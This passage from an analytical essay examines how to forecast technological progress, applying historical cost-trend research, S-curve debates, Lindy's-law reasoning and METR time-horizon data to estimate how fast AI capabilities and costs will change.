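The central forecast is 125-fold growth over three years, with a 95% interval from about 8-fold to 1,900-fold. If the forecaster knew that σ was exactly 0.5, the three-year margin would shrink from a factor of 15 to a factor of 8. Noise is hard to estimate from a single short series, which is one reason to collect records of many technologies.

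Testing more models each year would not narrow the interval much. Quarterly data would provide four times as many changes, but the drift estimate would still depend only on the first and last values. If shocks are independent, its error depends on the number of years covered, not the number of data points. More frequent data would mainly improve the estimate of σ.

#### How the formula did in historical tests

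Farmer and Lafond tested the method on the 53 technologies that had improved reliably. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the forecasting distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple random walk implied.

The likely reason is that shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose its value, 0.63, to make the predicted errors match the real ones, which they then did at nearly every distance. Estimates from the individual series averaged only 0.27, and the lower values they tried did not reproduce the errors. The simple formula is therefore best treated as a minimum. Doubling its variance raises the three-year margin in the example from a factor of 15 to about 47.

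The forecasts had no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had enough data to test this. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test properly. Some of their series contain clear changes of trend, and the measured errors include the effect of those changes.

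Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows how much a longer record helps. Module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with a σ of 0.15. Using 33 yearly changes and the corrected model, they gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their 95% interval for 2030, 17 years ahead, extends about a factor of 8 either way. The interval for the six-year series in the example is wider than that only three years ahead.

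Solar power also had less noise, and Farmer and Lafond found that noise generally rises with speed. A straight line fitted to their technologies gives σ = 0.02 + 0.76a, where a is the yearly decline in the logarithm of cost. For a series that changes by a factor of 5 a year, this formula gives a σ of 1.2, and another curve they fitted to the same technologies gives 0.7. Both figures are extrapolations, because no technology in the sample changed nearly that fast, but they suggest that the σ of 0.5 in the example is optimistic.

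### Whether maturing technologies follow S-curves

*Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) summarises the usual engineering account, in which progress is a chain of S-curves and each curve approaches a natural limit before the next begins. If this pattern were reliable, a forecaster could treat slowing growth as a sign that a limit was near.

In work that began with a 2005 study, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis found a much less regular pattern, in which technologies often go for years without improving and then improve sharply. For example, gas-discharge lighting stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which was improving every few years. Gas discharge then improved substantially and overtook arc discharge again.

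An S-curve fitted to gas-discharge lighting in its tenth year without improvement would have shown a convincing but incorrect ceiling. Each burst of improvement followed by a pause looks like a small S-curve, so a long history can contain several. A single curve fitted to the whole history would have a poorly defined ceiling, and one fitted to the latest burst would not predict when the next would begin.

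The airspeed record, which rose through successive designs and then stopped rising, fits the usual account better. It shows that progress in a whole field can end for good, or at least for decades. However, no one could have predicted the speed at which the record would stop from the limits of propellers and early jets.

Most of the cost series in the databases show no such levelling off, perhaps partly because of what they measure. A cost can keep halving without reaching zero, so it has no built-in limit like the maximum score on a test. On a logarithmic chart, a cost curve flattens only if some part of the cost stops falling.

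Fuel limits how far the cost of coal power can fall. Farmer and Lafond note that coal's price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power. A typical plant turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Raising that to two-thirds would halve the plant's fuel use once, whereas the cost of solar modules halved every seven or eight years. This limit is inferred from physics and the price of a raw material rather than from a curve fitted to past costs.

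Computers, by contrast, improved superexponentially over very long periods, according to studies by Nordhaus and by Nagy and co-authors that Farmer and Lafond cite. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

The evidence for S-curves is much stronger for adoption. Wagenvoort's thesis uses 120 adoption histories, which are S-shaped but not symmetric, so a logistic, which is symmetric, is often the wrong S-curve even for adoption. Growth in production seems to fall between adoption and cost. Farmer and Lafond's early work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

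That last finding is relevant to training compute, which resembles production more than cost. A history of steadily falling costs is therefore weak evidence that the largest training runs will keep growing at 5× a year.

### AI's yearly rates beside other technologies

Epoch AI has compared the falling cost of AI with cost records of this kind. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives this rate for the period since 2023. Less detailed evidence suggests a similar pace back to late 2021.

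Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. These are ratios of logarithmic rates, so a 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices implies that batteries became 13^(1/18) = 1.15 times cheaper each year. That agrees with the 100-fold fall in battery prices between 1991 and 2024 that TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could* (2026) reports from Epoch's data. Dividing 13 by 18 would give less than 1, which would mean that batteries were getting more expensive.

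The next table compares the AI trends with the fastest historical cases and two slower ones. The rates for DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors and solar modules come from Farmer and Lafond, and those for computing and batteries come from Roodman and Bye's ratios.

| Series | Change per year | Period or length of record | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, for a given benchmark score | 13× cheaper | since 2023 | cost |
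| DNA sequencing | 2.3× cheaper | 2001 to 2013 | cost |
| Hard disks | 1.8× cheaper | 20 years | cost |
| Transistors | 1.6× cheaper | 38 years | cost |
| Computing | 1.5× cheaper | 1940 to 2001 | cost |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15× cheaper | 1991 to 2024 | cost |
| Solar modules | 1.1× cheaper | 1980 to 2013 | cost |
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 1.5× better | since 2023 | cost, inverted |
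| Training compute | 5× more | since 2020 | amount of computing used |
| METR's time horizon | 3.6× longer, or 10× at the November 2026 pace | 2019 to 2025 for the lower rate | length of task |

The cost rows are comparable because each tracks the price of a fixed result or a fixed unit. At a rate of 13× a year, a given AI result would become about 2,200 times cheaper in three years. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, a watt of solar capacity took 57 years, from 1956 to 2013, to become about 2,330 times cheaper.

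Time horizons and transistor counts have no common unit. A model with twice the time horizon can do longer tasks, but nobody knows how that gain in ability compares with the gain from doubling the transistors on a chip. It therefore makes little sense to say that time horizons are growing several times as fast as Moore's law.

Training compute has grown because chips have improved and spending on them has risen. The improvement in chips can be compared with historical data on the price of computing. Performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by about 1.5× a year, which is similar to the rate for computing in the twentieth century. AI's unusually fast growth comes from increased spending on chips and from getting more out of each operation.

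#### How firm the 13-fold figure is

The cost of AI has fallen unevenly. Roodman and Bye found that it fell each year by a factor of 7 to 10 on game puzzles and 16 to 19 on mathematics. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath barely changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. This pattern resembles the uneven progress of gas-discharge lighting.

Other researchers have used different tests and periods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual decline. It also cites a study that found a 24.5-fold annual decline on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold decline on another. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance, with the fastest in the latest year. All of these rates exceed the long-run rate for DNA sequencing.

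The rate of decline also depends on how recently a capability was first reached. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a newly reached score fell 75× a year at first, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. The 13× average mixes new and older achievements, none of them nearly as old as the battery or transistor series. The 4.7× rate better indicates how fast a capability's cost falls later on, and it is still about 1.8 times DNA sequencing's rate in logarithmic terms.

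Their best-known example is from the fast end of the range. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell by a factor of about 80 a year, six times the average annual factor.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices could be a growing subsidy. This could affect the estimate, but it can't explain most of the gap. A constant subsidy lowers every price by the same factor, so it doesn't change the rate of decline. If true costs had fallen only as fast as those of DNA sequencing, the subsidy would have had to cut prices by a further factor of about 180 in three years.

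Another reader, Mira, argued that the cost of dependable work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and would fall more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer. That objection is stronger, because historical cost series usually measure the cost of something customers buy, such as a unit of electricity, while a benchmark answer is only part of a finished piece of work. The databases also have problems with units. Farmer and Lafond's figures for television sets are not adjusted for large improvements in quality, so true progress was faster than the recorded fall in price.

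The data also cover different periods. TechSpot points out that Epoch's computing data end in 2001 and its electricity data in 1973. Epoch's comparison implies that DNA sequencing became about 1.9 times cheaper each year, while Farmer and Lafond's shorter series gives 2.3. In their series, the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost averaged 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.83. A year two standard deviations better than average would have made sequencing e^2.5, or about 12, times cheaper. AI's average pace over several years is therefore unprecedented among these technologies, but another technology may well have matched it for a single year.

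### How long fast improvement has lasted

Only 16 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving series contain 20 or more yearly figures. Most of those technologies improved slowly. The US price of milk, for example, fell by about 2% a year over 79 years. Only transistors, memory chips and hard disks became more than about 10% cheaper each year.

Decades of roughly exponential improvement are therefore common, but in this sample only computer hardware improved rapidly for decades. The three hardware cases are also not fully independent. Hard disks depend on different physics from transistors, but computers need both, so demand for one supports investment in the other.

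The databases probably overrepresent technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find but required ten years of figures, so a technology that failed after four years would have been left out. Farmer and Lafond then looked at each complete series and excluded 13 technologies without a reliable fall in cost, including nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. Their simulated forecasts therefore covered only technologies that turned out to improve, which nobody could have known at the time.

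Farmer and Lafond checked whether a few unusual series were driving their results by repeating the analysis 10,000 times, each time removing about half of the technologies at random. Errors grew in the same way. This guards against dependence on particular technologies, but it can't correct for technologies that never entered the database, so the true chance that progress stalls is probably higher than their tests imply.

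A similar selection affects AI. People compare it with other technologies because its recent progress has been exceptional, and exceptional progress in a noisy process is partly good luck. A growth rate measured over six outstanding years is therefore more likely to be above the long-run rate than below it. AI may still improve faster than any technology in the databases for years to come, but its record is too short to show how much of the recent rate will last. The cost histories also give little reason to expect AI's slowdown to be a smooth approach to a ceiling. They are at least as consistent with a lower growth rate, or with a long pause followed by another jump.

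## Forecasting when the shape of the curve is unknown

The histories of other technologies do not show which curve AI will follow. Forecasters facing this kind of uncertainty have erred in both directions, predicting slowdowns that did not happen and extrapolating trends that were about to end.

### Bends that came late and growth that stopped

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a comparison by A. E. Hoekstra to show that the International Energy Agency, in its annual World Energy Outlook, repeatedly expected solar installation to level off, or even dip, after a year of strong growth. Installation instead kept growing at about the same rate.

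A forecast of constant yearly installation puts the inflection point at the present, because absolute growth stops rising there. If installation actually grows by 30% a year, a flat forecast is 23% too low after one year, 73% after five and 93% after ten. The first year's error looks small and each new forecast starts from the latest, higher level, so a forecaster can repeat the mistake for years.

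United Nations forecasters have done something similar with falling birth rates. According to Alexander, each new projection showed the decline easing, but rates in several countries kept falling steadily. The decline has to ease eventually because a birth rate can't fall below zero. Alexander thinks this may have happened in South Korea in 2025, though not yet in Colombia or Chile. Even if it did, the forecasters who had expected it years earlier were wrong about the date. In both cases the forecasts kept missing in the same direction, which a list of past forecasts and results would have shown.

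Alexander chose these examples to ridicule early predictions that growth would stop, so they can't show how often such predictions are right. Plain extrapolation fails badly when growth does stop. If a town of a million people has 1,000 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days, an exponential forecast exceeds the town's population within a month. Aviators had been setting airspeed records for about 70 years when the current record was set in 1976, and forecasts that extended that trend have been too high ever since.

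Outside knowledge would have helped in both cases. The size of the population limits an epidemic. For aircraft, Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country had reason to pay for its successor.

### Alexander's default rule

Alexander proposed in May 2026 that forecasters should, by default, expect a trend nobody can explain to last about as long again as it already has. Alexander calls this Lindy's Law and illustrates it with a geyser. A visitor who reads that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption within the hour, but one is quite likely if the last eruption was ten minutes ago.

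The arithmetic assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age now and T its total lifetime. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least a + s, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + s). The chance of that is a/(a + s), so

chance of ending within s years = 1 − a/(a + s)

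Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. It reaches 50% when s equals a, so the median forecast is seven more years.

Using the formula after learning the trend's age also requires us to assume that, before seeing any data, we thought a lifetime of 1 to 10 years as likely as one of 10 to 100. This produces a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the trend's total lifetime exceeds a given length falls as a power of that length. The power here is 1, so the distribution has no finite mean. If "as long again" refers to the mean rather than the median, the power has to be 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Alexander uses the median but admits not knowing what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

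The choice of starting date matters even more. The last column gives the range that should contain the remaining time in half of all cases.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Time remaining, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, when progress sped up | 2.5 years | 44% | 10 months to 7.5 years |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% | 2.3 to 21 years |
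| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 12.5% | 4.7 to 42 years |

Which row applies depends on what would count as the end of the trend. If the trend is rapid improvement of any kind, 2012 or 2019 is a reasonable start. If it is growth at a particular rate, it began when the rate changed in 2024, and a further speed-up would end it just as a slowdown would. Combining the 22% with the present doubling time of under four months would therefore be a mistake, because that pace is only about two and a half years old. Epoch AI found the 2024 speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, so forecasts for other kinds of work may have no such change to use as a starting date.

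One objection to the rule is that people don't study AI at random moments. They ask how long a trend will last once it has become spectacular or expensive, which may be late in its life. The rule would have misled forecasters about the airspeed record in 1976, when it would have given record-breaking even odds of continuing until about 2046 and only a 1.4% chance of stopping within a year. But 1976 was picked with hindsight, and events given a 1.4% chance should occasionally happen.

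The rule also ignores that an exponential is much harder to sustain for the next seven years than it was for the last seven. Seven more years of growth at 5× a year would multiply the training compute of Grok 4 by 78,000. The total would be about 200 times what all the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have done in a year. Chips and spending will grow too, but a forecaster who knows these figures is less ignorant than the rule assumes.

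Alexander concedes that understanding the process is better and uses the rule mainly to put the burden of proof on anyone who is confident that progress will stop soon. They should offer a model of the causes or explain why the rule doesn't apply. This is fair, but a 22% chance, let alone 44%, is too large for a planner to ignore.

### Forecasts from causes

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, explained why the fast growth of time horizons should be temporary, based on the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows 4× a year and reinforcement learning uses 1% of it. Raising that share to 10% within a year increases reinforcement learning compute 40-fold. Another 40-fold increase the following year would use the entire budget. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total.

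The essay therefore predicted that doubling times would lengthen from about 3.5 months back to seven. Its chart shows this happening by the end of 2026, but its text says growth will start to slow in 2026 and return fully to the old pace in 2027. Two years at the fast pace would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been otherwise. The essay also allowed that growth might instead accelerate as AI tools speed up research.

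METR's November 2026 update is evidence against the earlier date. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as before. But a doubling time estimated from several years of models responds slowly to a recent change, so it helps to check the latest horizon too. Claude Opus 4.5, from late November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's David Rein explains this figure in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026). The table shows the horizons that different growth rates imply a year later.

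| Pace after Opus 4.5 | Horizon in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 52 hours |
| Slowing evenly to seven months over the year | 29 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 16 hours |
| METR's update | about 40 hours |

The forecast of an immediate return to a seven-month doubling time looks wrong. The forecasts of a gradual slowdown and an unchanged pace are each within a factor of 1.4 of the result, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon. The comparison will be clearer by the end of 2027, when a horizon that started at 40 hours would reach about 145 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 490 hours with a 3.6-month one.

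Readers of the essay pointed out that horizons at 80% success looked different even in February. After o3 they seemed to have returned to a gentler slope, with Opus 4.6 close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. A forecaster who predicted a slowdown without naming a success rate could have claimed to be right based on one chart despite being wrong on the other.

Forecasters had already erred in the other direction about reinforcement learning. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back on arguments that expanding it could bring an eight-hour time horizon by that summer. Developers expanded it greatly, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. The cause was real in both cases, but knowing it was not enough to predict how large its effect would be or when it would come.

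AI that speeds up AI research could push growth upwards. In the version of its original paper titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected substantial automation of research once horizons reached tens of hours. The *AI 2027* group has now changed its forecast because of evidence that AI is speeding up research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is then a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

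Before this estimate, the most bullish member of the group gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the members who wrote the update expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Readers can see which observation moved the forecast and how uncertain that observation is. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration puts AI's contribution anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4.

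### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put a cause into equations. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the computing used for experiments, λ is how strongly experiments drive progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives efficiency's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow at a steady rate, this settles where A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments also grow at the same rate, then

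horizon growth rate = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth rate

Here γ is the percentage by which horizons lengthen when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, γ must be constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

Their γ of 0.454 and a λ/β of 0.95, taken from other work on OpenAI, give a multiplier of 0.89. If compute grew fourfold each year, horizons would therefore grow by a factor of 4^0.89, or 3.4, each year, close to METR's original trend of doubling every seven months.

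To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training methods barely change within a family, so compute accounts for most of the difference between its models. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope shared by both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and training data. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

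For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

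A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

In the model, computing rather than researchers limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI researchers would change it more if their numbers and skill grew quickly, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

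The dates in the table are now outdated. Horizons reached about a working week in November 2026, before the slowdown was due to begin. They have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, which under the model would require compute to grow 13-fold a year. Compute actually grew closer to 4- or 5-fold a year, so something else, probably reinforcement learning, drove the rest of the growth in horizons.

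Compute growth could still determine how fast horizons grow from here. If the doubling time immediately lengthened to 14 months, horizons would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about 29 months, in the spring of 2029. Even with this severe slowdown, month-long tasks would arrive about four years before the date in the published forecast.

### A forecasting procedure worked through on published horizons

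Forecasters should choose the measure and the error scale before looking at the results, because otherwise almost any outcome can count as a success. A prediction that AI would handle week-long tasks in late 2026 is correct on METR's tasks but far off on the in-house work that Naam describes. The example below is a forecast of the longest 50% horizon that METR has published, with errors measured in doublings.

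Even a well-defined measure can stop making sense at higher levels. Cotra suggests that many month-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, which a team of AI agents could share. If so, time horizons might rise sharply once agents can reliably do about 80 hours of work. Anyone forecasting beyond that level should state what happens to the forecast if METR changes or retires the measure.

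Next come the rival curves. This example uses three, each starting from the latest record:

- The long pace continues the average growth rate since GPT-4 in March 2023, when the horizon was 4 minutes.
- The recent pace continues the average rate since o1 in December 2024, when it was 39 minutes.
- The levelling curve starts at the long pace, and its growth rate then halves every 180 days.

The forecaster refits the curves at several past dates, using only earlier points, and compares each forecast with the next result. Hiding some tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian did, is a suitable way to test an estimate for an existing model, but testing a forecast requires hiding the results from later dates. The table shows three such forecast tests, with values in hours.

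| Last model used in the fit | Next result | Long pace | Recent pace | Levelling | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 12 |
| Opus 4.6 | November 2026 update | 49 | 86 | 28 | 40 |

The recent pace was the most accurate in the first two tests and the least accurate in the third, where its forecast was more than one doubling too high. With errors measured in doublings, the sums of squared errors are 1.0 for the long pace, 1.4 for the levelling curve and 1.8 for the recent pace.

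If a typical error is one doubling and errors follow a normal distribution, these scores give each curve a weight proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is its sum. The weights are 40% for the long pace, 33% for levelling and 27% for the recent pace. They remain close to equal thirds because three noisy results contain little information about the shape of the curve.

Small changes in the data could reverse the ranking. The published figures come from three versions of METR's task suite, and a change of suite can shift a horizon by more than half a doubling. The last result is dated by METR's update rather than the model's release. If the model came out two months before the update, the recent pace would score slightly better than the long one. An assumed error of one doubling is not excessive, given how far errors in the human times could move horizons, according to ErnestScribbler.

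Refitting the curves to data through November 2026 and projecting a year ahead gives about 230 hours for the long pace, 330 for the recent pace and 100 for the levelling curve. Their weighted average, taken on a log scale, is about 190 hours. Combining the spread between the curves with a typical error of one doubling gives an 80% range of roughly 65 to 560 hours. The random-walk formula described earlier would widen this range for forecasts further ahead.

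Cotra's forecasts show why the range should not change sharply after one new result. After Opus 4.6, Cotra abandoned the January median of 24 hours and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is much closer to the January median. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that it justified only a smaller revision.

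Over long periods, errors in the growth rate affect a forecast more than errors in the starting level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example that starts from o1's 39-minute horizon and uses a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Doubling the starting horizon shortens that time by only 218 days, whereas halving the doubling time shortens it by 2.4 years. The same extrapolation gives 6.3 hours for November 2026, less than a sixth of METR's figure.

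The last step is to state in advance which observations would change the forecast and by how much. If METR's longest horizon in November 2027 is 65 hours, on tasks long enough to measure it properly, the weight of the levelling curve would rise from 33% to 73%. A result of 560 hours would cut that weight to 4% and make the recent pace the most likely of the three curves. An earlier check would do much less to distinguish the curves, because in May 2027 the highest and lowest still differ by only a factor of 1.5.
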